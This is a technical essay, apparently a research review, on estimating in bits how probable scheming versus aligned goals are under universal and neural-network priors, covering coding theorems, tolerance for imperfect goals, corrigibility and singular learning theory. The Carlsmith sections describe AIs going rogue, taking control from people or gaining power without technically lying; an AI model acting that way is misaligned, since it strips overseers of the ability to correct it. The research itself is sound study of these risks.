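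The test must also be an actual program, because the search has to run it. "Has complexity of at least 990" is a short, precise condition on 1,000-bit strings, but no program can confirm that a string meets it.

### The 40 free bits

In Hubinger's calculation, the whole class of schemers takes *l* bits to describe and its simplest member takes *l* + *b*. Unless the class has a lot of information about the halting sequence, the Epstein–Levin theorem implies that one of its members also takes about *l* bits, so *b* can't be larger than the theorem's constand logarithmic terms. This bound on *b* is an inference from the theorem, and Hubinger doesn't draw it in his comment.

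The reason is easier to see with a larger number. Suppose finishing an objective took 4,000 bits instead of 40. Hubinger's formula would then put the simplest schemer at 4,080 bits. But if any ending gives an objective that leads to scheming, an ending of 4,000 zeros will do, and a program containing the 80-bit beginning and an instruction to fill the rest with zeros might be 150 bits long. If only one ending in a thousand leads to scheming, the zeros may not work, but one of the first few thousand simple endings probably will. Specifying which one adds about ten bits to the description. The description length of the class also rises by about ten bits, because the class has lost 99.9 percent of its mass.

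Under a universal prior, this supports Hubinger's use, in his 2022 talk, of the simplest objective in each class to estimate the size of the class. It also limits the 2024 example, in which the class and its simplest member supported opposite conclusions. They can disagree by a modest number of bits, but not by thousands for any class that an ordinary process could produce, so under this prior a counting argument can't give a very different answer from a simplicity argument.

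The same holds for the aligned goals. In the version of the example where the acceptable set takes 70 bits to describe, its simplest member should also take about 70, rather than the 100 the example assumed. The comparison is then roughly 70 bits against 80, whether it is between the simplest goals or between the whole sets.

The theorem also implies that accepting near misses substantially shortens the description only if some of them are much simpler than the ideal goal. If every acceptable goal took a million bits to describe, the acceptable set would take nearly a million bits too, no matter how many goals it contained.

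A goal drawn from the prior need not be the simplest of its kind. Epstein's summary of the theorem, that the simplest element dominates the prior of a natural set, is true up to the theorem's slack but easy to misread. Consider all strings of 1,000 bits. The string of 1,000 zeros has the same prior probability as the whole set, to within a constant factor. So do the incompressible strings taken together, because "copy out the next 1,000 random bits" is a short program. A random draw therefore has a substantial chance of producing a string with no short description. Similarly, the set of schemers could have a very simple member that training is not likely to select.

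### Constants and logarithms

The theorem is much less informative about differences of 10 or 20 bits, as in the worked examples. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) notes that results in this field hold relative to a fixed universal machine and only up to additive and logarithmic precision.

The logarithmic terms alone are large enough to matter. In the version that Muchnik and colleagues prove, a set that costs *k* bits has a member of at most

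*k* + K(*k*) + log₂ K(*k*)

bits, plus a constant and the terms that depend on how typical the set is. K(*k*) is the cost of describing the number *k* itself. A common code for whole numbers (Elias delta coding) spends 11 bits on the number 80, and the logarithm of 11 is about 3.5. For a class of 80 bits, these two terms therefore allow a gap of about 15 bits.

| Cost of the set | Gap allowed by the two logarithmic terms | As a share of the cost |
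|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | about 15 bits | 18% |
| 1,000 bits | about 20 bits | 2% |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 33 bits | 0.003% |

These are upper limits on the gap. But schemers were ahead by only 20 bits in Hubinger's example, and acceptable goals were ahead by only ten in the version that counted both sides. A gap of 15 bits on one side and none on the other could reverse the second lead and cancel most of the first.

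The constant is worse because it includes the program that finds the list and looks up an entry, and that program's length depends on the universal computer. Even a program that translates between two ordinary programming languages can take hundreds or thousands of bits. The theorem shows that the gap can't keep growing as the objectives get longer, but it doesn't rule out the 40-bit gap in the 2024 example, which is much smaller than a constant of that size.

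The theorem can settle the comparison only if the two sides differ by far more than the slack. If the simplest acceptable goal took 100,000 bits and the simplest scheming goal took 1,000, schemers would have much more prior mass whichever way one counted. If the estimates were 100 and 80 bits, choosing a different universal computer could reverse the answer.

### Programs with limited time

Neither theorem limits how long a program can run. A short program that finds a goal by searching through 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates therefore counts as a short description of that goal, even though no physical computer could finish running it. A trained network has limited computation for each answer, so it couldn't carry out the search. It would have to store the result, which might take many more bits.

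Levin remarks that such results usually have straightforward versions for limited memory, but often not for limited time. The obstacle is one-way functions, which are quick to compute but impractical to reverse. A short, fast program can check whether an input produces a given output, even when the only short program for finding that input runs an impractically long search.

Levin's complexity Kt accounts for time by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Under Kt, the search bound becomes nearly useless. Suppose the first goal to pass a *t*-bit test is number N in the list. The search takes at least N steps, so its Kt value is at least *t* + log₂ N. But writing down the goal's position in the list takes about log₂ N bits and hardly any time, so the search program has no advantage over writing out the answer.

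A hard time limit can even bring back the large gaps. One example is the set of 1,000-bit strings that no program shorter than 990 bits can print within a trillion steps. Under a prior that counts only programs that finish in time, this set takes a few dozen bits, because copying random bits is fast, while every member takes at least 990. Yet a short program can list the whole set, given enough time, so the set contains little information about the halting sequence. This follows directly from the definitions and shows that the theorem doesn't carry over if one just adds the time limit to both sides. However, listing that set would take an extremely long time, so sets like it might not arise in practice either.

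There are some positive results for single objects. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), the proof of the coding theorem depends on unlimited time, and it was unclear whether a version for Kt holds. Zhenjian Lu, Igor Oliveira and Marius Zimand proved a version for rKt, a randomized variant in which programs may toss coins. If a fast algorithm outputs a string with probability δ, the string has a short description of this kind. The proof also gives an efficient way to find the description from the string, the algorithm's code and δ.

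For a string with probability δ, their bound is about 2 log₂(1/δ) bits, twice the ideal length. A string with probability 2⁻⁸⁰ is therefore guaranteed a description of about 160 bits, plus smaller terms, while the original theorem gives 80 bits plus a constant. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) describes such results as partial progress, because they fall short of the best possible length and rKt allows exponential running time. For randomized programs limited to polynomial time, whether short descriptions even exist was a known open problem.

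Researchers have also used a third measure, probabilistic time-bounded complexity, in which the description may refer to a long random string that the decoder also has. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) singles it out as particularly useful because of its coding properties. All three measures are still defined using programs on a universal computer, and these coding theorems apply to single strings. Comparing sets of goals would require a further argument, and a prior over a network's weights would need its own coding theorem.

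## How does tolerance for imperfect goals change the number of bits?

Accepting near misses enlarges the set of acceptable goals, but how much depends on which near misses would really be good enough. Writers on AI safety disagree about this, partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind.

### How wrong can a goal be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow target in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind with every human value except boredom, our wish not to repeat the same thing endlessly. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel it had made great discoveries when it had made none.

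In both cases, losing one value makes the future nearly worthless. Yudkowsky wrote that more than one loss would be fatal in this way, but that some would not. So even on his view, a goal can be wrong in some respects and still be acceptable. He didn't say how many values are essential, and the number of bits depends heavily on that.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for a simple model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can take resources from any missing attribute that is above its minimum and use them to increase one that is in its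 goal.

This need not be a disaster. In one of their examples, a system recommends content for a person who cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.

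Their main theorem gives conditions for a much worse result, in which the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low. This happens if a missing attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or very bad.

A small example that meets these conditions has two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed zero. The person's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, and each further unit lost takes away more. The best state is x = y = 0, with a utility of −2. A robot that maximizes only x pushes y as low as it can.

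| Lowest value y can take | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 0, y = 0 | −2 |
| −1 | x = 1, y = −1 | −3.1 |
| −5 | x = 5, y = −5 | −148 |
| −10 | x = 10, y = −10 | −22,026 |

The robot has the same goal in every row. Whether that goal is acceptable depends on how much damage the robot can do to the attribute it ignores.

A robot that cares about both attributes but weighs them wrongly does far better. If it gives x twice the proper weight, it stops at a utility of about −2.1, no matter how far y could fall. With ten times the proper weight, it stops at about −3.5. It stops because x has diminishing returns, so the robot soon has little to gain from more of it. In this example, the goal has to include both attributes, but their relative weight can be quite wrong.

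### Aiming for an AI that accepts correction

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that hard optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of roughly no value to people. He says he has yet to see a rigorous argument for this, and notes that the usual reasoning would also apply to small differences between two people's values. *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* calls for a formal understanding of when unlimited optimization leads to catastrophe.

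But Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and lets people shut it down or change its goals, rather than a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to shape the whole future without ever correcting it. A sovereign AI should be judged by whether the future it most prefers is a good one, while a corrigible AI should be judged by whether it turns down opportunities to take power. Carlsmith thinks an AI with rather strange motivations could still turn them down.

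Carlsmith imagines two AIs that both behave honestly in training. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in certain cases. If honesty is enough to keep the first AI safe, schmonesty will keep the second one safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations the second AI actually encounters. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photos, which an AI can do with a slightly wrong concept of a cat. The same concept is more likely to fail when the AI tries to produce the most catlike image possible, because a search for extremes tends to find the cases where the concept is wrong.

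Carlsmith presents this as his current guess and says he is open to arguments that corrigibility is fragile too. He also describes ways corrigibility could fail. An AI that pursues a long-term outcome and has a rule against lying might find a way to take power without technically lying. If the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, but too much weight may make the AI so cautious about breaking it that the AI becomes useless. The weight therefore has to fall within a range of unknown width.

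Carlsmith's standard is looser than the sovereign one, but it also rules out some goals that the sovereign one accepts. An AI with perfect long-term values might take control from people in order to do more good, and Carlsmith counts that as going rogue even if the future turns out well. In informal notes the year before, he wrote that the fragility of value mostly explains why a takeover would be bad, and that a takeover could happen without it. If taking over were easy enough, an AI might do it even if a world run by humans already gave it 99 percent of what it wanted.

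Paul Christiano suggested in 2017 that some near misses might correct themselves, in an argument quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI would instead prefer to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it didn't yet share them perfectly itself. Christiano described this as a broad basin of attraction, like a valley in which a ball rolls to the bottom from many starting points. If he is right, training only has to produce some goal in the basin, and the relevant number of bits is the number needed to specify the basin as a whole.

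*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, work out what is wrong with it and fix it. Corrigibility is necessary because an AI without it would generally have reasons to interfere. On that description, the width of the basin depends on the engineers as well as the AI, since a flaw in a corrigible AI won't be fixed if nobody notices it. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that a strong form of corrigibility requires working out what human values are, and that this becomes more important as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. If so, a sufficiently capable corrigible AI might need almost as precise a goal as a sovereign.

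### The same goal in different circumstances

An unacceptable goal can become acceptable if people limit what the AI can do with it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this for incomplete goals in two ways.

The first approach is to have the robot leave every attribute not included in its goal unchanged. With a suitable goal, any gain the robot makes is then a gain for the person. This is difficult because the robot must avoid changing many things that nobody has listed.

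The second method is to update the goal regularly. At each update, the person picks the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Each goal works for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources, but the person has to update it before the world changes too much. Combining the two methods lets the person eventually reach the best possible state with goals that mention only two attributes at a time, the ones that give the most and the least utility for the resources they use.

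A very incomplete goal is good enough for a robot that people keep correcting, though the same goal would be disastrous if they left the robot alone with it. The missing information is still needed, but people supply it through their corrections. The robot has to let them make those corrections, so the acceptable set still excludes goals that would lead it to interfere.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about dangerous situations, by which he means those where an AI has a real chance to go rogue. The AI only has to behave well in the ones it meets, and developers can reduce that number. Suppose a typical goal from training makes the right choice in 99 percent of dangerous situations, independently each time, and a single wrong choice is fatal. If the AI meets 1,000 such situations, the chance that it gets all of them right is about one in 23,000, which is 14.5 bits. If it meets only 50, the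 chance is about 60 percent, or 0.7 bits. In practice, one mistake might not be fatal. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could use the others to help deal with them.

### From precision to bits

For a rough idea of how tolerance affects the number of bits, suppose a goal is a point in a space with *k* dimensions. One dimension might be the weight the goal gives to honesty, and another the weight it gives to variety. In each dimension, the acceptable values take up one part in *r* of the full range. If the prior is uniform and the dimensions are independent, the probability of an acceptable value in one dimension is 1/*r*, and the probability of acceptable values in all of them is (1/*r*)ᵏ. The cost of the acceptable set is therefore

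*k* log₂ *r* bits.

| | One part in 1,000 | One part in 100 | One part in 10 | One part in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 dimensions** | 199 bits | 133 bits | 66 bits | 20 bits |
| **10 dimensions** | 100 bits | 66 bits | 33 bits | 10 bits |
| **5 dimensions** | 50 bits | 33 bits | 17 bits | 5 bits |

Yudkowsky has compared human value to a phone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar. Specifying a ten-digit number takes 33 bits because it has ten dimensions, each with a precision of one part in ten. If only the first five digits affected who answered, 17 bits would be enough.

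In the case with 20 dimensions, loosening the precision from one part in 1,000 to one part in ten shortens the description by 133 bits, from 199 to 66. If only five of the dimensions matter, the description takes 50 bits at the stricter precision and 17 at the looser one, because any value is acceptable in the other 15, so they add no bits.

Dimensions can also need different amounts of precision, which fits Yudkowsky's view that only some losses are fatal. The total is then the sum of each dimension's log₂ *r*. If five dimensions need one part in 1,000 and the other 15 need only one part in ten, the total is about 100 bits, half of it from the five strict dimensions.

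Having many different kinds of acceptable goal reduces the number of bits much less. A million acceptable regions of equal size, with no overlap, are together a million times as probable as one region, which saves log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. With 20 dimensions, doubling the acceptable range in each saves the same amount. At a precision of one part in 1,000, finding that two of the dimensions don't matter also saves about 20 bits. Saving the 133 bits that came from loosening the precision would require 10⁴⁰ separate regions.

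If a thousand alternative moral theories would each be acceptable, that saves only about ten bits. Someone who thinks an aligned goal takes few bits therefore has a stronger case if they can show that goals can be imprecise, or that few things are essential, than if they list acceptable theories.

Yudkowsky's score in *Measuring Optimization Power* counts bits in the same way, but for outcomes rather than goals. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what counts as a random try when someone calls a result one in a million. The score depends on how outcomes are chosen at random, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the default distribution an explicit part of the definition. This distribution can describe what someone expects to happen if they don't act. The prior over goals plays the same role here, and the uniform prior in the table is only a convenient example.

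A uniform prior also shows why it can be a mistake to use the number of bits needed to specify a single goal. Suppose there are 20 dimensions, and an acceptable goal must be right to one part in 1,000 in each. A single goal takes 399 bits if each dimension has a million steps and 598 bits if each has a billion, but the acceptable set takes 199 bits in both cases. Recording goals more finely can make the description of a single goal as long as one likes, without changing the chance of getting an acceptable one.

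This gap mostly disappears under a universal prior. Any range that covers a thousandth of a dimension contains a value with at most three decimal places, so a program can list 20 such values in about 200 bits, plus a little overhead. At least one acceptable goal therefore takes about as many bits to describe as the whole set does under the uniform prior.

### When the dimensions aren't independent

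Multiplying the probabilities, as the formula does, is valid only if getting one dimension right doesn't affect the chance of getting the next one right. Otherwise, each probability must be conditional on the earlier dimensions being right.

Suppose there are 20 dimensions and each on its own has a one in ten chance of being acceptable. The formula gives 66 bits. But perhaps all 20 depend on whether the model has picked up roughly the right concept, so that once the first is acceptable, each later one has a 90 percent chance. The first dimension then takes 3.3 bits and the other 19 take 0.15 bits each, for a total of about six bits. Dependence can also raise the total above 66 bits, if doing well on one dimension tends to push another out of range.

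The same issue comes up in arguments about the corrigibility basin. One objection is that an AI's goal can drift in a vast number of directions and that correction would have to work in all of them. A broad basin would be very unlikely if correction succeeded or failed independently in each direction. But the directions aren't independent, and training may only ever move a model in a few of them.

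The number of bits also depends on the shape of the acceptable set. The formula assumes a box, in which each dimension has its own limit and an error in one doesn't reduce the error allowed in another. If the *total* error has to stay small, the acceptable set might be more like a ball that just fits inside the box. In two dimensions the ball is a circle that fills 79 percent of the square, a trivial difference. In 20 dimensions it fills only about one part in 40 million of the box, which adds 25 bits, more than the roughly 20 bits saved by having a million alternative regions.

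Sometimes errors cancel out instead. If only the balance between two weights matters, both can be far too high as long as they are too high by the same amount. Two dimensions that each seem to need a precision of one part in 1,000 then take about ten bits together rather than 20.

Finally, the prior need not be uniform. If it isn't, the prior probability of the acceptable range replaces 1/*r*, and this probability may have little to do with the range's width. If the prior puts 90 percent of its mass in the acceptable range of each dimension, 20 independent dimensions take about three bits. If it puts 0.1 percent there, they take about 199 bits, even if the range covers half of the possible values.

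A universal prior might give more probability to goals with something essential missing than to goals that are a little off, because a program that leaves a value out is often shorter than one that includes it with a slightly wrong weight. The mistakes in Yudkowsky's examples are omissions of this kind. This is an inference from how the prior works, and it depends on how easily a program can describe each value.

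Extra tolerance also helps little if the prior puts almost no probability near the ideal goal. In a recent comment quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky says he now puts less emphasis on the fragility of value because current methods aren't good enough to produce a near miss. He expects training to get some parts of a goal roughly right in familiar cases, but expects the goal to lead to very different outcomes in unfamiliar ones. If he is right, slightly widening the acceptable set would add few of the goals that training is likely to produce.

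### The shortest description within a given distance

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory on lossy compression, such as shrinking a sound file by dropping frequencies nobody can hear. Distortion measures how much the copy differs from the original, and the rate is the number of bits used to store the copy. Claude Shannon worked out the lowest rate that can keep the average distortion below a given limit for data from a random source.

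For a long sequence of fair coin flips in which a share δ of the flips may be wrong, with δ at most one half, the answer is 1 − H(δ) bits per flip, where

H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

Storing 1,000 coin flips perfectly takes 1,000 bits. If 1 percent can be wrong, it takes about 919 bits, and if 10 percent can be wrong, about 531. Roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences differ from the original in at most 10 percent of flips, so the set of acceptable copies also takes about 1,000 − 469 = 531 bits under a uniform prior.

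Shannon's theory is about averages over many possible originals, but there is only one ideal goal to approximate. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study a version for individual objects. For an object x and a distortion limit δ, they define

*r*ₓ(δ) = the smallest C(y) for any y with *d*(x, y) ≤ δ.

Here *d* is the distortion and C is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that differs from K by at most a logarithmic term. If x is the ideal goal and δ is the tolerance, then the acceptable set consists of the goals y that meet the condition, and *r*ₓ(δ) is the length of the shortest description of any of them. This is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest acceptable goal under a universal prior, apart from the small differences between C, K and the logarithm of the prior. Vereshchagin and Vitányi write about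 strings, so applying their definition to goals is an inference.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for a broad class of distortion measures, if raising the tolerance makes the set of strings within range 2ᵐ times as large, the shortest description gets at most *m* bits shorter, up to a logarithmic term. The reduction is close to this limit for random strings but can be far smaller for others. In one of their examples, it is almost zero over a wide range of tolerances. The table shows roughly what this example implies for strings of a million bits.

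| Share of bits that may be wrong | Typical random string | Vereshchagin and Vitányi's example |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 bits | 732,000 bits |
| 1 in 6 | 350,000 bits | 82,000 bits |
| 1 in 3 | 82,000 bits | 82,000 bits |
| 1 in 2 | almost none | almost none |

Between the second and third rows, the number of acceptable strings grows by a factor of about 2²⁶⁸'⁰⁰⁰. The random string's description gets 268,000 bits shorter, as one would expect from the size of the set. The other string's description hardly changes, because none of the newly acceptable strings is much simpler than the best one already available. (The theorem guarantees a string with this behavior only up to an error term, which becomes small relative to these totals for very long strings.)

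An experiment with a noisy image shows how the savings can level off. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an image of a cross in which some pixels had been changed at random. Reproducing the noisy image exactly took about 3,100 bits, but a description of about 250 bits gave a picture that differed from the original, clean cross in only three pixels. Most of the remaining bits described the noise. Experiments like this use ordinary compression programs to estimate Kolmogorov complexity. De Rooij and Vitányi did this for several kinds of data in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*.

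Human values might be like the noisy cross, with a fairly simple core and many details that arose by accident. If an AI could get the details wrong without much harm, a little tolerance would save most of the bits, and more tolerance would save little until it allowed part of the core to be left out. But if some of the details are essential, as boredom is in Yudkowsky's example, a description that omits them isn't acceptable.

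How much tolerance changes the number of bits depends on how one measures the distance between goals. A goal that lacks only boredom is very close to the ideal if distance means the number of missing values, but extremely far from it if distance means how much worse the world would be with a powerful AI pursuing that goal. The definition of *r*ₓ(δ) allows either measure, but only the second gives the acceptable set, which changes with the AI's abilities and with how well people can correct the AI. The second measure is also much harder to work with, because the results that relate the size of a set to the shortest description assume that a computer can check whether two objects are within a given distance. For goals, that would mean predicting what the AI would do to the world.

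## How does a prior over network parameters assign bits to a set of goals?

Developers train an AI by adjusting the weights of a neural network, not by searching through programs or lists of goals, so the relevant prior is one over weight settings. Under this parameter prior, the mass of a set of goals is the total probability of the weight settings that give the model a goal in that set. If every setting is equally probable, the mass is the share of settings that do so.

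The parameter-function map is many-to-one, and so is the map from functions to goals, since two models could write in different styles and still have the same goal. The definition assumes that each network has one identifiable goal, which may not be true of a network with a patchwork of narrow drives.

Almost no random setting of the weights gives a model that can pursue a goal. Specifying any set of capable models therefore takes an enormous number of bits, but aligned and scheming models share most of them. If aligned models took 1,000,000,070 bits and scheming models took 1,000,000,080, only the ten-bit difference would affect which kind training favors.

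### Weights that are free to vary

Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, and all 2¹⁰⁰ settings are equally probable. The network computes one acceptable function when ten of the weights have particular values, whatever the other 90 are. It computes each of another 4,096 acceptable functions when 20 weights have particular values.

| | Number of settings | Prior mass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
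| The simplest acceptable function | 2⁹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 bits |
| One of the other functions | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 bits |
| All 4,096 other functions | 2⁹² | 2⁻⁸ | 8 bits |
| The whole acceptable set | 5 × 2⁹⁰ | 5 × 2⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 bits |

Here too, the less probable functions together outweigh the simplest one, by four to one.

In real networks, a neuron's incoming weights are free when its outgoing weights are all zero, because they then have no effect on the output. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this to put an upper limit on how many bits a function takes when a much smaller network could also compute it.

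For example, a network with ten inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,100 weights. If each weight has four possible values, including zero, writing them all out takes 2,200 bits. If three hidden neurons are enough to compute a certain function, the large network computes it when three of its neurons have the right 30 incoming and three outgoing weights and the other 97 outgoing weights are zero. That fixes 130 weights, at two bits each, and leaves 970 free, so the function takes at most 260 bits. The three neurons can be any of the 100, in any order, which saves about 20 more bits.

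The number of bits a goal takes can also depend on network design choices that have nothing to do with goals. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons but the function needs only ten. In an ordinary network, Buzaglo and colleagues' construction fixes about 10,000 weights per layer, because it has to cancel the input that the ten useful neurons receive from the 990 unneeded ones in the layer before. If each neuron also has a scaling factor that can switch it off, the construction fixes only about 2,100 parameters per layer.

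### Getting the bits back

A second derivation of the 7.7 bits shows why being free to choose any member of the set reduces the bits needed to specify it. Suppose someone sends a colleague the weights of the 100-weight network. Writing them out takes 100 bits. But if only ten of the weights affect the function, the sender can use the other 90 to encode an unrelated message. The colleague gets a working network and a 90-bit message, so the network itself accounts for only ten of the 100 bits.

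If the sender can use any acceptable function, there are 5 × 2⁹⁰ settings to choose from. That choice can carry a message of about 92.3 bits, which leaves a description length of about 7.7 bits.

The general version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from the prior P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log₂(Q(*w*)/P(*w*)) over settings *w* drawn from Q.

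Let A be the set of acceptable settings, and let P_A be the prior after one rules out everything outside A and rescales the rest. For any Q that puts all its probability inside A,

KL(Q‖P) = −log₂ P(A) + KL(Q‖P_A).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P_A. The description length of the set is therefore the smallest KL divergence from the prior among distributions supported on the set. Buzaglo and colleagues use this identity for the set of networks that fit the training data.

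Any distribution over parameter settings in the set gives an upper limit on the set's description length, equal to the distribution's KL divergence from the prior. In the example, this divergence is 100 bits for a distribution that always produces one exact setting and 10 bits for one that spreads evenly over the simplest function's settings. Only a distribution that spreads over all the acceptable settings reaches 7.7 bits.

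### Does a short program make a function probable?

The number of weights each function needs is an assumption of the example. Arguments about program length apply here only if a function's share of the weight settings is related to the length of its shortest program.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a connection that works in one direction. They consider any rule that turns random inputs into outputs. For a network, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions. One can describe any output *x* as follows:

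1. Run the rule on every possible input and add up the probability of each output.
2. Give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable outputs. An output with probability P(*x*) gets about log₂(1/P(*x*)) bits.
3. Describe *x* by giving the rule and the codeword.

If the rule itself is short, K(*x*) can't be much larger than log₂(1/P(*x*)). An output that has no short description must therefore be improbable. Since no algorithm computes K, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃ from a compression method, and they propose the approximate bound

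P(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K̃(*x*) − *b*).

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rule but not on the output. For the folding of RNA molecules with 55 units, the slope *a* was about 0.32, so ten more bits of estimated complexity lower the limit by a factor of about nine, compared with 1,024 for a slope of 1.

The bound applies only to a rule that is simple compared with its outputs, nonlinear, and able to produce many outputs from a much larger number of inputs. It also fails if many outputs have short programs but the compression method cannot compress them, as with the digits of π. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet these conditions. The rule is simple because it only reads in the weights, places them in the network and runs the network on every input.

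But this is only an upper bound. A function with a short program might still be very improbable because few settings of the weights compute it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) calls having many simple but improbable outputs a signature of simplicity bias. Levin's coding theorem rules out such outputs under the universal prior, because every short program is itself a probable input.

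Outputs far below the bound can't together take up much of the prior. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs aren't simple, so a random draw usually gives an output fairly near the bound. This doesn't establish that any particular simple output is near the bound, because that output may be an exception.

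The length of the shortest program for an acceptable goal, the bits needed to specify the most probable acceptable goal, and the bits needed to specify the whole set are close together under a universal prior, but can be far apart under a parameter prior. Suppose the acceptable goal with the shortest program has K = 20, but hardly any weight settings produce it, so it takes 60 bits under the parameter prior. Suppose also that 2²⁵ other acceptable goals have K = 45 and take 50 bits each. Then the shortest program is 20 bits long, the most probable single goal takes 50 bits, and the whole set takes 25. All of these goals satisfy the bound with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

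So the bound can show that a set of goals is improbable if all its members are complex and there aren't too many of them, but it can't show that a set is probable. An argument for scheming that starts from the existence of a very simple scheming goal requires a lower bound on the probability of simple goals, which Dingle and colleagues didn't prove.

### Is the bound empty?

Carlsmith worried that a bound of this kind, which he calls the Levin bound, might be almost uninformative. For any distribution over weights, one can assign the shortest codewords to the most probable functions. Probable functions then have short descriptions by construction, which resembles the "trivial simplicity" he warns against elsewhere.

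The description has to include the rule as well as the codeword. If the rule is short, a probable function has a short program on an ordinary computer with no built-in information about the network. A long rule can make the full description long even when the codeword is short, so a short codeword alone doesn't imply that K is small.

Dingle and colleagues give an example where the connection between probability and simplicity fails. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by random strings of 32 bits, and turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs came from more than half of the inputs, but these probable outputs were no simpler than the others. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output has only 32, so a description that includes the matrix is much longer than the output. When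 they instead built matrices by shifting a single row along one place at a time, a bias toward simple outputs appeared, but only if that row was very simple.

The bound applies to any rule with a short description, though not to every rule. Because it is this general and its constants can be large, Carlsmith is right that we learn little from it about neural networks in particular. He finds experiments that use an independent measure of simplicity more informative.

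The condition on the rule may also fail when training starts from a pretrained model. The rule that maps a *change* in the weights to a new function has to include all the pretrained weights, which could take billions of bits to describe. This is an inference from the bound's conditions, so a result about randomly initialized networks may not apply to later training.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a broader criticism. Any predictor one can run corresponds to some computable way of assigning description lengths, and the paper doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat a network's prior as a stand-in for the universal prior. Even if this is right, one can still measure a set of goals by its mass under the parameter prior, because the definition of mass doesn't involve programs. The criticism applies only to attempts to calculate that mass from program lengths.

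### How volume shrinks with tolerance

Weights can take so many values that it makes more sense to treat them as continuous. A set of weight settings then has a volume. The settings that match a given function exactly often have zero volume, so we have to measure the volume of settings that match it to within some error ε.

Singular learning theory, which builds on theorems by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. Apart from a slower logarithmic factor, it follows the law

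V(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ,

where λ is the *learning coefficient* and *c* is a constant. The cost in bits is then

−log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/*c*).

Each time the permitted error halves, the cost goes up by λ bits.

If a network has one weight *w* and its error is *w*², the error is below ε when *w* is within √ε of zero. The volume of this acceptable region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the network has two weights and the error is the sum of their squares, the acceptable region is a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight doesn't affect the error, λ is still 1/2. In well-behaved models, where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) therefore describes λ as an effective count of parameters.

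The *local* learning coefficient applies the same idea to the area around one setting. A network might have several regions of good settings, each with its own λ and *c*. As ε approaches zero, the region with the smallest λ comes to have nearly all the volume, but at a larger ε another region may have more.

For example, suppose one region has λ = 5 and starts at 50 bits because it takes up little of the space, while another has λ = 10 and starts at 0 bits.

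| Permitted error | Region with λ = 5 | Region with λ = 10 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 75 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| 1 in 1,024 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 99 bits |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 150 bits | 200 bits | 150 bits |

The region with the larger λ has 2²⁵ times as much volume as the other at an error of 1 in 32, but only 1/2⁵⁰ as much at an error of about one in a million.

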